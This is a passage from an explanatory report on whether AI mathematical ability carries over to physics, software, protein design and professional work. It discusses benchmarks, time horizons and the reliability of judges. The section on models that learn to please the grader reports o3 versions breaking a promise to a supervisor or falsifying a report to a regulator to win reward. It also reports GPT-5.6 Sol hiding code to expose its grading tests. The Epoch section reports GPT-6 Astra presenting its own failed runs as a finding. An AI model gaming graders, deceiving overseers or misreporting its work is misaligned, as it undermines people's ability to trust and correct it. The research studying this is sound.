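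Both risks are smaller in mathematics. A proof assistant rejects a proof that is only mostly complete, and it can't become biased toward long ones. It still accepts a long proof if it is valid, as it did with the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so a model can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses without any concept of a grader. A more capable model may also work out what the grader rewards. In July, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure this. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), measuring it is hard because a model that tries to please its grader behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader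 rewards what they intend.

They solved this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

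Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Continued training made the model's honesty depend far more on what it thought would earn a reward. In a second test, where the model could finish only by falsifying a report to a regulator, the gap between the two conditions was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

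They also tried harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, the company's leadership or a fictional EU law. Training made little difference when two of the other parties conflicted with each other. This control suggests that the change was specific to graders and not a growing tendency to obey whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

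Deliberately training models to cheat had a similar effect. When outside researchers trained an open-weight OpenAI model to cheat on tests, the average shift in its behaviour in response to the grader's wishes rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training had a much smaller effect on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, raising the shift from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from a model released in 2025, at a stage before safety training, and from beliefs that researchers had planted. They show that training can create this tendency, but not how often a finished product behaves this way. Still, this is one of the few experiments on carry-over that used a leading company's own training run, and it found that an unwanted habit carried over. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit, because finding out what the grader rewards is useful in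 almost every training task.

The habit of trying to please the grader does least harm where the check is perfect. In Lean, the only way to satisfy the grader is to prove the statement. Computer code leaves more room to pass without doing the work well. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. Essays leave even more room, because a grader who likes confident prose and long reference lists may not notice a weak argument.

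A model that thinks about graders also makes carry-over harder to measure. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into models instead of stating them in the instructions, partly because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A researcher testing whether a model has learnt to write good history therefore has to consider that the model may be writing for whoever marks the essay.

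## Results in science and software

Training experiments use small models and short runs, so they don't show how the strongest models perform outside mathematics. Developers and researchers now test those models on physics calculations, software and protein design. Results in each of these fields can be checked, but less completely than Lean checks a proof, or more slowly and at greater expense. These tests can't show that training on mathematics caused a model's success in physics, but they can show whether a model that is strong in mathematics is also strong in physics.

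### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is the closest of these fields to mathematics. Its calculations often end in a number that a program can compare with a known answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations of this kind from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and that a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

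Contributors often took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it. One question asks for the "Page time" of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. The Page time is roughly when information begins to escape. The published calculation is for five-dimensional spacetime, but the question asks about four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program that handles the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the question.

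Five agents, each a model with tools for running code, tried all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without | Cost of all 50 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 at list prices |

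Each agent ran only once in each condition. A system that was right 91% of the time would get at least 49 out of 50 about one time in twenty, so Astra's true rate could be somewhat lower than 98%.

No physicists took the test, and the comparison with people rests on estimates of how long they would need. The marking is more informative. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several further problems, then consulted the specialists who had written them. In every case the specialist's solution contained a subtle error, and the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Checking against an answer key is weaker than using a proof assistant, because the key itself can be wrong. It would also miss any mistake that the specialist and the model shared, which could have happened here because some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems.

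The agents did almost as well without web search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of theoretical physics. Gowers credits models with the same breadth of knowledge in mathematics, and this breadth seems to help in physics for the same reason.

Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known technique extends a known result. People had already done most of the open-ended work by picking each question, making sure it had an answer and often adding numerical values so that a program could mark it. Agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October, and Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons from their own experience. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is just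 as interesting, and current agents are bad at changing direction in this way. Agents asked for new problems also tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The team could not measure either weakness and accepts that other researchers may have had different experiences.

A model's strength can also vary between branches of physics. *PHYRD* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce and extend published work in the field. On its "Discover" tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36 of 39 points in quantum physics and 30 of 31 in astrophysics. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max nearly matched it in quantum physics, with 35 points, but scored only 10 in astrophysics. Since a score in one branch of theoretical physics can be a poor guide to another, a score in mathematics can't be a safe guide to physics as a whole.

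### Software

Tests check a program quickly but incompletely. AI developers train models on code with reinforcement learning, as they do on mathematics, so good results in software mainly show that the same method works in a second field. They are weaker evidence about whether mathematical ability carries over to other work.

METR publishes the best-known measure of progress here, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and have models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

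To find the horizon, METR fits a line to each model's results:

log(odds of success) = a − b × log(human time)

The numbers a and b differ between models. The horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero, where the odds are even. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds are even halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at four hours. A four-hour horizon does not mean the model works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes or fail after a whole day.

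The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

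The growth rate is better established than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the task times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. With an error of that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could really be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

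The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

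In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took a person eight hours or more. Having two people each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Measuring AI systems therefore becomes more expensive as they complete longer tasks.

The tasks are also tidier than a programmer's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A colleague may reject code that passes its tests. The size of this drop gives some indication of how much a horizon overstates what models can do in ordinary work.

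### Research without a test

For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release.

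These results are relevant because METR tested public models on both kinds of work at about the same time. Models that could complete half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours did not produce one evaluation that an expert wanted to use. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to choosing a research direction. However, the judges were specialists in this work and may have been hard to please. METR also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may not last. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

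In AI research, writing the code for an experiment is fairly checkable, but choosing the experiment is not. If models could do all of this work, AI would speed up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used the company's internal evidence to look for such a speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot examine much of the case for these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

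By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed the new model's above-trend results to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

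Both statements could be true if AI helps a great deal with part of the work. Suppose that a part takes a share s of the total time, and that AI makes it k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes 30% of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.37 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only 1.43 times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Two other explanations are possible. The laboratory's models may have improved between the October report and the interview. The speakers also had different incentives. A finding of strong acceleration in a safety report could create pressure for stricter safeguards, while an executive benefits from saying that AI progress speeds up further progress.

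Data on how companies' own staff use the models suggest that ordinary research tasks are much harder for AI than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at a success rate of 80%, which are shorter than those at 50%. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. That is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal use (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (roughly 9 minutes).

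Some of this difference probably comes from how the figures were produced. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a measurement. Staff also sometimes ask for impossible things, an objection Naam discusses, while a benchmark leaves such requests out. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so at least part of the gap is likely to be real.

### Protein design

Designing a protein that binds to a target molecule means choosing a chain of building blocks that will fold into a shape that sticks to that molecule. No program can reliably predict whether a design will bind, so designs have to be tested in a laboratory. Biologists usually use specialised AI models for this work. On 24 November OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could do it by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins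 based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

An 11% success rate is more useful than it sounds, because testing shows which designs work. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that does. A laboratory can test 20 proteins but not millions, whereas Lean can check millions of attempts at a proof, so a model has to be right far more often in protein design than in Lean.

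The test also measures only binding, and a protein that binds may still make a useless drug, for instance because it sticks to healthy tissue too. The 11% is hard to interpret without the rate that specialised programs reach on the same targets, since some targets are much easier to bind than others.

Of these cases, this is the best evidence that ability carries over, because the models were general-purpose and the results were checked outside the computer. But specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result can't be credited to the general-purpose models alone. OpenAI's models may also have learnt a good deal of biology directly, in which case their skill with proteins owes little to mathematics.

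### Do mathematics scores predict other scores?

The same few models lead in mathematics, physics calculations and software, which suggests that a model that scores well in one field tends to score well in the others. Analysts measure this with a correlation, comparing how far each model scores above or below the average on two benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if the models' scores on the two benchmarks fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

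In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the single scale that best accounts for the differences between models across many benchmarks, and then for the scale that best accounts for what remains. The first scale measured general capability, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The second distinguished models that are good at long tasks with tools but weaker in mathematics and in interpreting images, as Claude models tended to be. A mathematics score therefore helps to predict other scores, though it predicts Claude's less well.

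A correlation between models' scores in different subjects does not establish that ability carries over. Three companies might spend $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion on training, each putting half into mathematics and half into physics. If a model's score in each subject depended only on the money spent on that subject, the company with the largest budget would still come first in both and the one with the smallest would come last in both. The correlation would be close to 1 even though practice at mathematics had added nothing to physics. Comparing models from different years has a similar effect, because a model from 2026 will beat one from 2024 at almost everything, whatever the reason for its progress.

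A better test would compare models whose developers had split equal training budgets differently between areas. If ability carries over, a model trained almost entirely on mathematics should do nearly as well at physics as one trained on both. Companies rarely publish how they split their budgets, so outsiders can run this comparison only on small models, as Yin and colleagues did with mathematics and chat.

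Comparing models from the same month at least removes the effect of time. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind GPT-6 Astra on the physics calculations, with 46 correct to Astra's 49. On First Proof's ten research problems in mathematics, Anthropic's system, which uses Opus 5.5, solved three, while Astra on its own solved seven. That difference would have been hard to predict from the physics scores. But ten problems is a small sample, and Anthropic's system declined to answer half of them.

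Epoch AI found signs that AI was improving faster than before on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, both of which companies had targeted in training. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. If training on mathematics greatly improved a model's general ability, progress should also have sped up on tests like this one. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

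All of these comparisons can include only work that somebody has turned into a benchmark, and, as Naam points out, automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks. We cannot infer from a high correlation between mathematics and software how either relates to work that has no benchmark.

### Finding the problem and the data

In October the astrophysicist Adam Frank argued that science differs from mathematics because scientists don't start with a ready-made problem and data. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and the axioms mathematicians already accept were enough to settle it. An astronomer looking for planets has to decide which stars to observe and for how long, then work out whether a faint dip in a star's light was caused by a planet, a spot on the star or a fault in the camera.

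The results of 2026 answer part of this argument. One problem in the collection by Chandra and colleagues asks for the width of the disturbances that form in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. The question supplies no measurements, so a solver has to set up and run a simulation, extract the velocities and measure the disturbances. Astra got this right, so an agent can produce its own data when known equations can generate them. On other problems, agents also found the papers they needed.

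*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from beginning to end. At its highest effort setting, Astra spent an average of $26.91 and 1.7 hours per attempt, compared with $2.33 per problem in *TheoPhysEval*. Half of the attempts cost less than about $15, but one in twenty cost more than $90. These costs don't measure success, but they show how much more work a project takes when nobody has reduced it to a single calculation.

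Frank's argument is stronger when the data come from the world and the equations are unknown. The only physics problem that Astra failed with web search asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, much as scientists infer laws from measurements. No other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to work back from imprecise data. One failure is weak evidence, especially as the solution involved some play on the terms of the question.

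Frank's argument does not rule out training a model to choose experiments. The outcome of an experiment eventually shows, at least in part, whether it was worth doing, so it could serve as a reward. But each reward would take laboratory time and money, and a disappointing result might be due to a poor choice, faulty equipment or bad luck. A model learning to prove theorems gets reliable feedback on millions of attempts, and no laboratory could evaluate experiments at anything like that rate.

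## Results in writing, scholarship and professional work

When no program or experiment can mark a piece of work, researchers have to ask people to judge it, usually through a blind comparison. A model and a professional answer the same request, and a second professional picks the better answer without knowing which is which. The resulting percentage depends on the judges and the choice of tasks as well as on the model, so it is less solid than a score in mathematics.

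### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accountancy and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, people in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI runs the test and also sells models, which is a reason for caution, although in 2025 it ranked a competitor's model first.

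Results are very different for freelance work, where AI agents still fall short of professionals on most projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and game development, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in late 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave new rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (about 38 of the 240 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

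GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on GDPval and 6% on the freelance projects. The kind of work probably accounts for most of the difference. Many GDPval tasks require a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, whereas many of the freelance projects require a 3D model, an animation or a piece of audio, which an agent has to make with specialist software. GPT-6 Astra's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and on Bloom's Erdős problems differed just as widely, for much the same reason.

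GDPval also leaves out much of what makes professional work open-ended. Each request comes with all its files and instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they had less context. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right response, and who may have to revise it afterwards. GDPval tests neither the conversation nor the revision. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expected progress on them to go along with real usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. GDPval's 220 tasks also include only five per occupation, too few to show how good a model is at law in particular.

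The tasks in the Remote Labor Index are longer and messier, but their length does not seem to make them harder. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for models, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human needed increased. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, although they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A model's time horizon in software therefore does not predict which of these projects it can do.

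Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, found that 45.6% of the first agents' failed submissions fell below a professional standard, and that 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing files or empty folders. The most successful agent completed 2.5% of projects, mostly small jobs. It earned $1,720, or roughly $290 per completed project, while the average project in the collection was worth over $580.

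For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it. Some of the improvement since 2025 probably came from this arrangement and from the larger budgets, and the rest from better models. A client using Fable 5 would still have to find the 38 good results among 240 without an automatic checker like Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs.

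### The same brief for a model and a person

One freelance project shows how hard it can be to judge professional work. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image of the bathroom, but it had made the image separately with an image generator, and its 3D model of the same room was a misshapen block with no surface detail. Someone who compared only the pictures could easily have accepted the work. A client who didn't open the 3D file might have discovered the fault only when a builder needed the real dimensions.

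Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed 3D model for the same brief, but the Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would not accept them as finished work. It reached the same verdict on Fable 5's engagement ring design. The ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer examination the prongs that hold the stone had a crude, rounded shape.

A flaw in research can be harder to see than one in a drawing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to test other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher would have rejected the finding after checking the settings, but a fluent report of it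 would have given readers no reason to doubt it.

Another task asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and supplied many examples. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, and here the flaw was obvious at a glance. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart, having worked out from the examples what to leave out without a written rule.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a test that gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, graphic design and research design. Each model got about the same context as a new employee and one attempt per task. Fable 5.1 and Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement, such as designing an informative experiment.

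A model can score 65% and still rarely meet all of a task's criteria. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each with a probability of 0.65, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a probability of about 0.93 for each. In the real test, some criteria were much easier than others, so the models may have met mostly the easy ones.

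On the other hand, Hong and colleagues had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. As with Epoch's list of open problems, such removals make AI look weaker than it is. Epoch also set the standard itself, and its staff were testing whether AI could replace them, which may have made them stricter than an outside client.

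### How reliable are the judges?

Two experts who compare the same pieces of work often disagree. In GDPval, human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that one of two pieces is really better, that each judge picks it with probability q, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

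q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82, so each judge would be wrong roughly one time in six. A model whose work is better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of comparisons, because the judges' mistakes would turn more of its wins into losses than losses into wins. A model whose work is better on 10% of tasks would win 24%. Random mistakes pull every score towards one half, so weak models score too high and strong ones too low.

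In this simplified case no model could score above 82%, but GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. This may be partly because GDPval counts ties as successes, or because judges agree more when one piece is clearly better. Judges may also share a preference for something other than the quality of the work, and a shared preference, unlike random mistakes, can produce a high score by itself.

A model can score higher on professional work without having better professional judgement, most likely by improving its presentation. In the 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 came first mainly because of its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and layout and to avoid wordiness, experts preferred its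 work 5 percentage points more often. Some of this gain may have come from more accurate work, but the instructions added no knowledge of law or nursing. Clients also care about layout, so it was reasonable for the judges to count it.

Judges can also guess which piece came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Judges who recognized AI work could have marked it up or down depending on their opinion of AI, so we can't tell which way this affected the results.

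Judging also takes far longer than checking a proof. Three graders each marked three attempts by every model at each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. If the graders made each one separately, testing a single model would have taken one person about a year of full-time work. A computer could check the Riemann proof in under half an hour.

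To save time, OpenAI built an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, close to the 71% agreement between two humans. But the Center for AI Safety's experience suggests that such agreement may not last. It built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of earlier models' work, as people had. With newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. The judge also overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.3.

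The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it can help track which model is ahead. Its main weakness, shared by the models it judged, was that it could not reliably operate the software needed to open and inspect the work. People who looked only at the finished image of the bathroom would have made the same mistake, so human judgement is a better test only if the judges take the time to inspect the work itself.

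### Fiction

Readers' preferences are harder to interpret in fiction, because a story's quality can't be checked by measurement. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages of up to 450 words written by AI models and by writers with a Master of Fine Arts degree. The same writers and college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of passages blind, on the quality of the writing and how well it matched a particular style. The writers never judged their own work. The researchers registered their questions in advance, so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

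In one study, readers preferred passages by AI trained on copyrighted books to passages by expert writers. This is strong evidence that a model can write a page of prose that people enjoy. But the task gave the model a style to match, a more clearly defined goal than most writing has. A first-time novelist, for example, has to find a style that nobody has specified.

A 90,000-word novel is also 200 times as long as the longest passage in the study. The researchers reply that a person can steer a model through a long book one short passage at a time, and that some companies and self-published authors already work this way. This is a good reason to expect more books with AI-written prose, but the person steering does much of the open-ended work, such as deciding what should happen and why. Gurung and Lapata's readers almost always preferred the real author's chapter. The two findings are compatible,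 because Gurung and Lapata's models were not trained to imitate particular authors and the human chapters came from published books.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (January 2026) analyses the explanations that judges wrote for their blind choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. They said that a passage was "easier to follow" or that it moved them, without examining how it did so. Language models are very good at writing clearly and smoothly, but a clear, smooth passage might still be forgettable or say nothing new.

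Professional writers reacted strongly when they learnt that a passage they had preferred came from AI. Some began to question their own idea of good writing, while others stressed that people and machines produce text very differently, or looked for a technical explanation. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

The writers may have judged the passages correctly and then looked for reasons to discount them, in which case AI can write at an expert level in short passages. Or their blind choice may have been a poor measure of what they value, which includes knowing that someone meant what they wrote. This ambiguity doesn't arise with mathematical proofs, because their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them.

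### Case reports, peer review and choosing experiments

Scholarship often has a standard form, which makes it easier to compare. A medical case report, for example, describes an unusual patient so that other doctors can learn from the case. *MedCaseAgent* (October 2026) describes a system that writes such reports on rare diseases from a patient's records and images. In a blind test, 32 clinicians with at least five years' experience of reviewing case reports each compared five AI reports with the published reports on the same patients. They judged the AI report stronger more often than the published one.

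The clinicians also tried to say which report came from AI, and 26 of the 32 were right about at most three of their five pairs. That is the number we would expect if they had all guessed at random, since a guesser would get four or five right with probability 6/32. This makes it less likely that a prejudice for or against AI decided their choices of the stronger report.

The result is impressive for the writing, which is part of a doctor's scholarly work. However, the clinicians only compared two accounts of each case. Doctors had already recognised that the patient's illness was unusual enough to publish and had collected the evidence.

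Peer review, in which scientists assess one another's papers before publication, demands more judgement. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviews came from three models of late 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All three raised more significant issues than the lowest-rated human reviewers. The difference was large, between 0.43 and 0.56 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison favours the model. No model differed reliably from the lowest-rated human reviewers in whether its criticisms were correct.

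A journal editor could therefore get useful criticism from these models, which are a year old and weaker than the current ones. But an editor also wants to know whether a paper with some problems still matters enough to publish, and ratings of individual criticisms don't measure that.

GDPval includes lawyers but no historians or philosophers. Models did worse than people on METR's task of scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to a philosopher's work.

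Epoch's tasks gave some evidence about choosing what to investigate, the most open-ended part of research. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. METR's staff were similarly unimpressed by evaluations that models designed. In both cases, though, a small group of specialists judged work in their own field, so a shared taste for a particular kind of experiment could have lowered the scores.

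*TasteVal* (2026) tries to separate the choice of experiments from the skill of running them. It compares AI with human experts who use the same coding agent and have the same limits on time and computing power. Slow programming therefore puts an expert at less of a disadvantage, and the test mainly compares which experiments each side chooses to run and how it interprets them. The 24 experts had done research on the subject of their tasks, and several had recently worked for leading AI companies or universities. Each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, knowing the problem only in outline, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

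At least two experts attempt each task, and the better attempt becomes the standard, which is harder to match than a typical expert's work. A model exactly as good as each of two experts would produce the best of the three attempts only a third of the time. So a model that beat the standard on a third of the tasks would be about as good as a single expert, although its score would look like a clear defeat.

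### The pace compared with mathematics

Scores in both kinds of work rose steeply over 2025 and 2026. The table shows the best published result at two dates for each of three tests.

| Test | Who or what marks the work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Practitioners, blind | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | 2.5% (late 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
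| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program | 31% (January 2026) | 98% (September 2026) |

The rise in mathematics is partly due to Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath in June. The percentages on different tests also don't measure the same thing, so we can't subtract one from another to find the gap between fields. But the table does show that AI improved at well-specified professional work over the winter at least as fast as it did at hard mathematics. GDPval scores rose by 37 points in seven months, while the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 31% in January to 40% in April.

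The models that did best at mathematics did not always do best at professional tasks. In OpenAI's April figures, GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 for harder problems, solved 39.6% of the Tier 4 problems, compared with 35.4% for the ordinary version, but it scored slightly lower on GDPval, at 82.3% compared with 84.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 22.9% of the Tier 4 problems yet reached 80.3% on GDPval. The extra ability needed to solve very hard problems seems to have made little difference to tasks such as making a spreadsheet or writing a nursing care plan, perhaps partly because most of these tasks don't require it.

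Scores that OpenAI published in September for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest faster progress in mathematics than in other work. Sol failed to solve 17% of Tier 4 problems, and Astra failed to solve about 2%. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from about 70% to 59% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, and from about 53% to 50% on its internal design tasks. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal tasks or how OpenAI marks them, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. It fits the view that mathematics is pulling ahead of work that depends on visual or practical judgement.

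Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that independently tests AI models, reported a mixed result for the same pair. On its test of long office projects, Astra was rated about 90 points higher than Sol on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. That lead corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's analysis was considerably better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. A judge who favoured presentation could therefore see no progress despite the better analysis.

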